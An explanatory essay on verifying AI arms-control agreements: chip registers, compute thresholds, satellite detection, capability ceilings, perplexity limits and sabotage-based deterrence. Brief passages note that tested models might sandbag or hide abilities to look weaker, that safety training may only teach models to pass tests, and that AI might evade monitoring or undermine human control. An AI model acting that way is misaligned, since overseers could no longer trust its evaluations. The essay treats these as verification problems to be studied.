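Chips are easier to limit than the theory predicts AI would be. A treaty that limits the total number of chips doesn't require inspectors to tell military chips from civilian ones, which may look exactly alike. Coe and Vaynman note that governments in the 1930s could similarly have made tanks easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, though this would have badly hurt the civilian economy. A cap on all AI chips would also restrict civilian uses, but less drastically than a ban.

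Inspectors can count chips without learning much about what the chips are used for. They would learn where the chips are, which could help an attacker, but satellites already reveal many of the largest sites. Records of what each chip was doing would be much more sensitive, since they could expose customers' data, research methods and military work. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is therefore milder in an agreement that only requires counting chips than in one that also requires checking how they are used.

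Model weights are much harder to inspect than missiles. A file of weights need not show whether its owner will use it to write business software or to attack a power grid, and the same file may do both. The inspector also wants to examine the very thing that the owner most wants to keep secret. A spy who stole the plans of an SS-19 missile would still have needed a factory to build one, but an inspector who copied a model could run it on any suitable chips.

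Tests in a secure computing environment, or mathematical proofs that a particular model gave certain answers, could serve the same purpose as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory by revealing a model's score but not its weights. But even a score can be sensitive. A government whose best model was weaker than its rival believed might refuse a test for the same reason that Britain refused inspections.

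For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them rather than which capabilities states possess. Other states can often observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the system behind it, but only after the attack has caused harm.

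## Limits on chips, data centres and training compute

Physical evidence works best for checking agreements that limit physical things. Two rival governments could agree to limit AI chips, data centres or the size of training runs without agreeing on what a trained model may be able to do. The United States and China have announced no agreement of this kind. They agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but did not limit chips or training. American export controls restrict China's supply of chips, but China did not agree to them.

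The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote 15 articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist. Its main limits are:

- No training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP.
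- No post-training run may use more than 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
- Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek used almost ten times the maximum to pretrain V4-Pro.

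### What a government can check without permission

Wasil and colleagues sorted ten ways of checking an AI agreement by what each would need from the rival:

| What it needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the rival (national technical means) | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| The rival's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
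| Agreed rules for chip design | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses |

A determined government could try to evade each of the first five methods. It might build underground or pump heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station, buy through shell companies, use older or home-made chips, and keep the staff small. Four of these methods detect hardware or money, so only a whistleblower is likely to know how large a training run was.

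Later reports put less weight on methods that don't need the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues examined six sources of evidence and thought only national intelligence might work without the other side's help. They treated satellite images as a supplement. They divided verification into four tasks: checking that declared models were trained as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden ones. Evidence gathered from outside mostly helps with finding hidden data centres.

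*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The report deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms might improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work. To verify these rules, governments would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre that could examine the evidence without exposing secrets. The report considered methods that need no cooperation to be of limited use for this purpose, although they can show the general scale of a rival's activity.

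### Caps and registers of chips

A cap would limit each country to an agreed number of chips. To show a breach, a rival would need to estimate the country's whole stock reliably enough to show that it exceeded the cap, but current estimates of smuggling into China alone span a range of more than a million H100-equivalents.

A register, in which each government lists its chips and their locations, is easier to enforce. An inspector can prove a violation by finding one unlisted cluster, without knowing the country's total. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to submit a register giving the location, type and number of chips in each cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where available. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had supervised their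 destruction, so an owner could not write off a chip and then repair it.

Customs records, sales records and informants could reveal chips missing from the register. A government could begin that work on its own, but it would need access to factories and company records to judge whether the register was complete. Even a complete register would not show what the chips were being used for, and it would miss clusters below the limit.

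A developer could try to exploit that gap by training one model on many clusters of 16 chips, so the draft also limits each unregistered cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. If each cluster holds a full copy of the model, that is enough to train about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. V4-Pro would need 20 times as much memory. The developer could divide a larger model among several clusters, but the clusters would have to exchange far more data.

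### Declared sites

An agreement could instead ban large groups of AI chips outside declared sites. A satellite image of an undeclared site, confirmed by an inspection, would be enough to show a breach. As with the missile launchers in SALT II, nobody would have to prove what the site was being used for.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would register the largest sites first, which are also the easiest to see. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, by day 100 for those above 100, and within two years for the rest. Under a rule taken from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, governments could not interfere with each other's satellites or conceal sites from them, so disguising a cooling plant would itself be a breach.

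Inspectors could also visit places that use suspicious amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal decision to inspect a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

The draft's weak point is that inspections require consensus on an executive council. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other government might treat a veto as evidence of cheating, but the veto would still keep the inspectors out.

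Twenty inspections a year would also cover very few of the small sites where chips could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 could draw more than 0.1 MW. Most of these contain few or no AI chips, and a hidden site might not look like a data centre. Inspectors would need other evidence to decide where to go.

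### A ban on training runs above a threshold

Whether outsiders could detect a breach of a limit on training compute depends on how high the limit is. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 H100s, which would draw about 38 MW at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 chips and 0.4 MW.

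| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power | Likely appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 380 MW | One of the world's larger data centres |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | A few shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

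Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the chance of detection falls sharply. A 10 MW site may cover only about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few ordinary buildings that small have. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment is no longer unusual. In one open-source test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence for an exact cut-off, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

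A breach of a 10^26 limit might therefore be visible, but a careful cheater could reduce the site's power use. Training with 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips, and using chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene site would bring the total power down to about 12 MW. If the training run could take 300 days, 4 MW would be enough. The developer could also divide the original 29,000 H100s among ten sites of less than 4 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

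Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a government would have to rely on chip registers and inspections. Scher and colleagues set the minimum cluster size for their register with this in mind. On their assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 100 undeclared H100s could reach the limit in about four months, but 16 would need two years. They think such small clusters would be hard to find. Baker and colleagues studied monitoring methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a breach of this limit could also be too small for those methods to detect.

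The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training would be even harder to check. The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on turning V3 into R1 would buy 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, or about six days on 1,000 chips. At 10% to 40% utilisation, that would be between 0.5 and 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector with the full records might be able to tell whether the training broke the limit, but an analyst using satellite images could not.

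Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a maximum for training compute. Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti each proposed 10^27 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed 10^25, and MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10^24. A limit of 10^27 is the easiest of these to check from outside, but it permits runs twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally have lower thresholds than national laws.

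Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Miotti's group would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need nearly eight years to reach the group's 10^27 FLOP limit. Inspectors could therefore look for oversized clusters instead of calculating how much training each has done, and they could find a breach before the forbidden run begins. A developer could still evade the speed limit by linking several smaller clusters.

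Governments have sometimes confined a ban to what they could detect. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests did not cover underground explosions because they were difficult to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. The same approach to AI would suggest starting with a high limit that satellites could help to enforce, then lowering it once inspectors had better access.

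### A halt to new construction

A ban on building or enlarging data centres would be the easiest limit to check by satellite, because satellite images show construction better than operations. Cleared land, new foundations or additional cooling units could reveal a breach. None of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared relies on such a ban, and the closest measures are limits on chip production.

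A halt on data centre construction would not cover new chips in old buildings. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, an owner who replaced every chip after five years would have about ten times as much computing capacity in the same building, with the same power supply and cooling. The halt would also not cover data centres inside existing factories. And it would be unattractive to China because it would preserve the American lead in computing capacity.

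Stopping chip production would close the first gap. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the executive council cap annual AI chip production, and they describe a complete ban as an alternative if inspectors could not prevent new chips from being smuggled. If governments also dismantled existing chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to keep chips and monitor them to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

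Enforcing such a ban would be easier than searching for hidden chips, because few companies can make AI chips. TSMC makes most advanced processors, three firms make nearly all high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. However, China is building its own supply chain. A satellite could show that a factory was working, but not whether it was making AI chips or phone chips, so this limit too would require inspections.

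### How a fixed threshold ages

As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models within any of these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Other estimates put the fall at a faster rate. Suppose that when an agreement begins, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is just capable enough to be dangerous. The table shows what it would take to train an equally capable model in later years, again over 100 days. The last column assumes the developer can obtain the newest chips, whose power use for the same work falls by a factor of 1.6 each year.

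| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 MW | 38 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 13 MW | 8 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.4 MW | 0.3 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.5 MW | 0.07 MW |

After one year, a single run within a limit of 10^26 FLOP could use three times the compute needed to train a dangerous model. The site needed to train one would also become too small for satellites to find reliably. This would happen within a year if the developer could get the newest chips, and within two if it had only H100s. Controls on new chips would therefore delay this somewhat. Real progress is also less regular than in the table. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to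 nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery might come with little warning.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. MIRI's draft would allow its technical body to change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it.

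A lower limit is harder to enforce. To keep up with threefold yearly progress, the register's minimum of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than one after three. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden sites fails before any other part of an agreement. Inspectors can still track new chips from the factory and watch declared ones, because they can deal with each chip individually, but the cost rises as more people become able to break the rules.

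### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the rate at which these limits become outdated. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as research on distributed training and better AI chips. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Finding an unapproved method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research.

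Enforcement would depend mainly on people. The draft provides for interviews, checks on where researchers work, whistleblower protection and resident auditors at some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people may be critical to frontier work. A government could plausibly keep track of a group that size. Finding a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder, and satellites would not help.

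AI systems now do some of this research too. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably. An agreement made now might also have to restrict what existing models work on. That would mean monitoring inference, which can run on far fewer chips than training, and the monitoring would be more intrusive.

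### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

A more basic objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Compute explained only about a third of the variation in test scores among the released models that Mertens and colleagues studied. A small model trained on hacking problems could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to translate documents. Scher and Thiergart themselves call pretraining compute a "highly imperfect proxy for risk", because danger can also come from post-training or from how people use a model. Baker and colleagues note that governments could verify perfectly that a run stayed below a limit and still not know whether the limit addressed their concerns.

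The draft accepts much of this. It favours limiting capabilities directly in principle, but argues that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute can be measured in advance. The draft sets the compute limit low to leave a margin for error, so the limit would also ban many harmless models. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

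This is a reasonable defence of a limit on new models, but such a limit does little about existing ones. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using the published models. Their limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements, but R1 gained a lot from a run of about that size.

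A threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads to an examination instead of a ban. MIRI's draft requires an examination for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must report the run beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, test it, and order a pause if the results are worrying. The threshold then only has to be low enough to include the models that might be dangerous, because the tests can identify which of them are.

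Examining the model makes a poor proxy more useful, but it sacrifices a lot of secrecy, because a rival's inspectors would see how a country's developers train their models. It also depends on the developer reporting the run. If the developer hides a run that takes 290 chips, the inspectors will never have a model to test.

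## Limits on capability and threats tied to it

A limit on training compute permits any model trained with less than the limit, however capable it is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A treaty that banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP would have permitted most of that year's Claude models.

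Governments could limit capability itself instead. The main designs require different evidence:

| Design | What would break the rule | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Red line on an ability | A model can do a forbidden task | Thorough tests of the developer's strongest model |
| Red line on an activity | AI systems do a forbidden kind of work, such as AI research without human direction | Records of how the developer uses its models |
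| Rising ceiling | A model scores above the current limit | Scores for all the developer's models on an agreed measure |
| Required wait | A new model starts work too early | The date the model became usable, and records of its use |

Satellites can provide almost none of this evidence. Without an agreement that grants access, a state would have to rely on spying, and some writers expect it to also threaten sabotage.

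### Fixed red lines

A red line might forbid any model that can break into a well-secured computer network without human help. A single success, like that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models on UK AISI's hardest test network, would prove a breach. If a model failed repeatedly, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on the same network, inspectors would still have to rule out sandbagging and a stronger model elsewhere before they could confirm compliance.

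Developers usually discover that a model has crossed a red line only after training it, when someone could already copy the weights. An agreement could require developers to stop earlier, when a model passes an easier test. The gap between that test and the red line would have to be larger than the improvement from one model to the next, which can be very large, as it was between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

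Governments may also not want to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armed forces want exactly the abilities a red line would forbid, such as hacking. They argue that without verification, each government would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret.

### A ceiling that rises by agreement

A capability ceiling is a temporary limit on how capable models may be, which the parties raise when their safeguards improve. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on such limits and require safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

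Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would cap AI capability across whole countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments would audit the data centres that held the chips. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. Development would then pause in the middle of the decade, when models were as capable as human geniuses, to give researchers time to make them safe. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 without the plan, ten years earlier than with it.

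To enforce the ceiling, inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing and how capable the resulting models were. According to the summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

Plan A would enforce the agreement partly by making data centres easy to destroy. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and either government could destroy the other's chips if it accepted losing its own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres might tempt a government to seize them, strike first, or destroy them during a false alarm. Unlike the weapons that nuclear deterrence relies on, these chips could not survive an attack.

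*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which describes in detail how governments would monitor chips and threaten to destroy them, but not how they would make decisions together. This gap is serious because the plan's ceiling on capability rises over time, and the governments have to agree on every increase. If each had a veto, the country that was behind could keep the ceiling low.

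The rivals would also need to agree on when safeguards were good enough. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on safety tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to pass them.

### A required wait

Anthropic's chief executive proposed narrower principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the wait as a way to prevent full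 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

A fixed wait has more effect when development is faster. The table shows how fast development could proceed, as a share of its normal speed, if all progress stopped during the wait:

| Normal time to develop a model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |

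The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could continue their research with older models.

The wait is difficult to check from outside. A foreign government can see when a company releases a model, but not when its staff began to use it, and they might use a checkpoint before training has finished. The company could also split one large advance into several upgrades, none of them "much stronger" than the last. An evaluator inside the company could examine its records for both kinds of evasion.

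Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a domestic slowdown would be far too short to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects that work to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If so, the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating, whereas Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take.

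### Perplexity as a yardstick

A ceiling on capability requires an agreed way to measure it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

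Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, or loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to the four tokens in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had split its probability equally among four possible tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

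Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in data and algorithms. If a developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model can comply with a compute limit but would still violate a perplexity limit. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy.

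OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on computer code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the sudden change might come from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test data was limited.

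### What a perplexity limit would miss

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures and several objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity describes the pretrained model and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' losses with their scores on a general capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these approximate figures:

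| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

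Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which it released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

A test of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much a limit could slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. Under a perplexity limit, capability would therefore rise about 52% as fast as without one, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar with computer code and web text. But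 Ivanov doesn't know whether it applies to the leading closed models, or how it would change if developers put all their effort into post-training.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would encourage that shift. Developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining, and they could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that such methods could accumulate unused. If someone then stole them, or a company abandoned the limit, capability could jump.

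Another of Kaplan's objections is that developers can manipulate the measurement through their training setup or the format of the test. A developer under a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction, which is easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. A subtler version might reduce the probability of one correct token in a hundred by a factor of a million. This would raise the average loss by

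0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14,

about five times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the developer's code and data, and train the model to recover any ability it is hiding.

Even so, they support the proposal, because a limit that only slows progress could still be worth having, and governments or companies could add rules on post-training later. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture advances made after pretraining and does not correspond to particular dangerous abilities. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

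### Whether a rival could check perplexity

Calculating perplexity requires the probability the pretrained model assigns to each token in a text. Anyone with the pretrained weights can calculate perplexity, as Ivanov did. But developers often release only the post-trained version of a model, and post-training changes the probabilities. A rival that can only query a closed model normally sees its answers but not the full set of probabilities behind them.

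An estimate of a model's loss based on chips and electricity use would be too rough. The losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differed by only 0.028, and loss also depends on data and methods that an outsider cannot see. Past trends would not have helped much either. The loss fell by about 0.12 from February to November 2026, compared with the fall of about 0.017 expected from the earlier trend.

A rival would therefore need the developer's cooperation, and the two sides would have to choose a text that neither had used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the companies' rates of improvement but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared text. The developer could then prove its model's result without revealing the weights, but it could still have a better model elsewhere or have deliberately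 made the tested one worse.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the fear of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. Under MAIM, a state would disable the dangerous project before it succeeded rather than wait to be attacked.

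Their case begins with what superintelligence could do. A state that controlled it alone might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of it, every country would be in danger. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so fairly easily. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

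1. Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by making a training run produce a worse model.
3. Openly attack data centres or power plants by computer.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Secret sabotage could be hard to notice because training results are difficult to predict anyway. Building a large data centre underground would protect it from some attacks but could take three to five times as long.

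Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this threat more predictable. Governments would explain which actions they might take, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals did not attack sites that only served customers. In future, an AI inspector might examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied, so that human inspectors would not see its secrets.

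### Whether states can see enough

A threat of this kind works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, and they report a 96.5% correlation between models' training compute and their capability.

Satellites can miss sites that a government has hidden. The correlation between training compute and capability covers models whose compute differed by a factor of up to about 1,000, and it is much less useful for comparing two large runs of similar size.

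In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues against relying on observation. Monitoring chips, data centres and compute does not reveal better algorithms, and Arnold cites the surprise over DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Progress might also come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories, and Arnold expects Chinese ones to be harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying could raise tensions, because an agency that steals information to judge a rival's progress could also use it to catch up. Governments might also spread false information.

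These problems could lead to both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design and fail to act.

A simple example shows how often a fairly accurate sign could mislead. Suppose 5% of large clusters host a dangerous project. A sign, such as an unusual pattern of computing, appears in 90% of those clusters and in 10% of the others. Among 1,000 clusters, the results would be:

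| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous project | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other work | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 (about 32%) of the 140 clusters that show the sign host a dangerous project. For a state to be 95% sure that a cluster with the sign hosts one, the sign could appear in no more than about 0.25% of innocent clusters. A second, independent and equally reliable sign would raise the probability to 81%, but requiring both signs would miss 19% of the dangerous projects.

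A frightened government might attack without waiting for more evidence. At 32%, an attack would look worthwhile to a government that considered missing a project more than 2.1 times as bad as attacking an innocent site (95 ÷ 45). A government that believes its survival is at stake could easily think so. Arnold warns that each side might attack early because it expects the other to do the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that poor information could cause conflict, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and fear each other even without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would make mistakes less likely. This is a reasonable defence of those measures, but it does not explain how states would get reliable information if a rival refused inspections.

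### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND doubted that even a credible threat would stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state would be essentially as badly off if it stopped voluntarily as if it were attacked, because it would lose the project either way.

Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, and a rival has a 70% chance of stopping the project by sabotage. The state gets nothing if it stops voluntarily, but continuing gives it a 30% chance of gaining 100, an expected value of 30. The threat therefore deters the state only if a successful attack would also do it more than about 43 in other harm (30 ÷ 0.7). Counting the money the state would spend on the project would make stopping somewhat more attractive.

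Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A state that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Its rivals could also threaten more severe action, adding the kind of extra penalty the calculation requires. If the state still refused inspections and negotiations, its rivals would learn how determined it was. But more severe threats also increase the risk of war, and the state may not believe them.

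The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their argument is weaker if the evidence is wrong and the target is an ordinary data centre.

Other critics argued that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own, which they call an intelligence recursion. They add that a deterrent can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

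The critic David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Even then, a rival could respond only if it knew the recursion had begun. Companies already use AI in their research, and the change to full automation could be gradual. Outsiders would find that change difficult to recognise, because models can do research on the same chips whether or not people still direct it.
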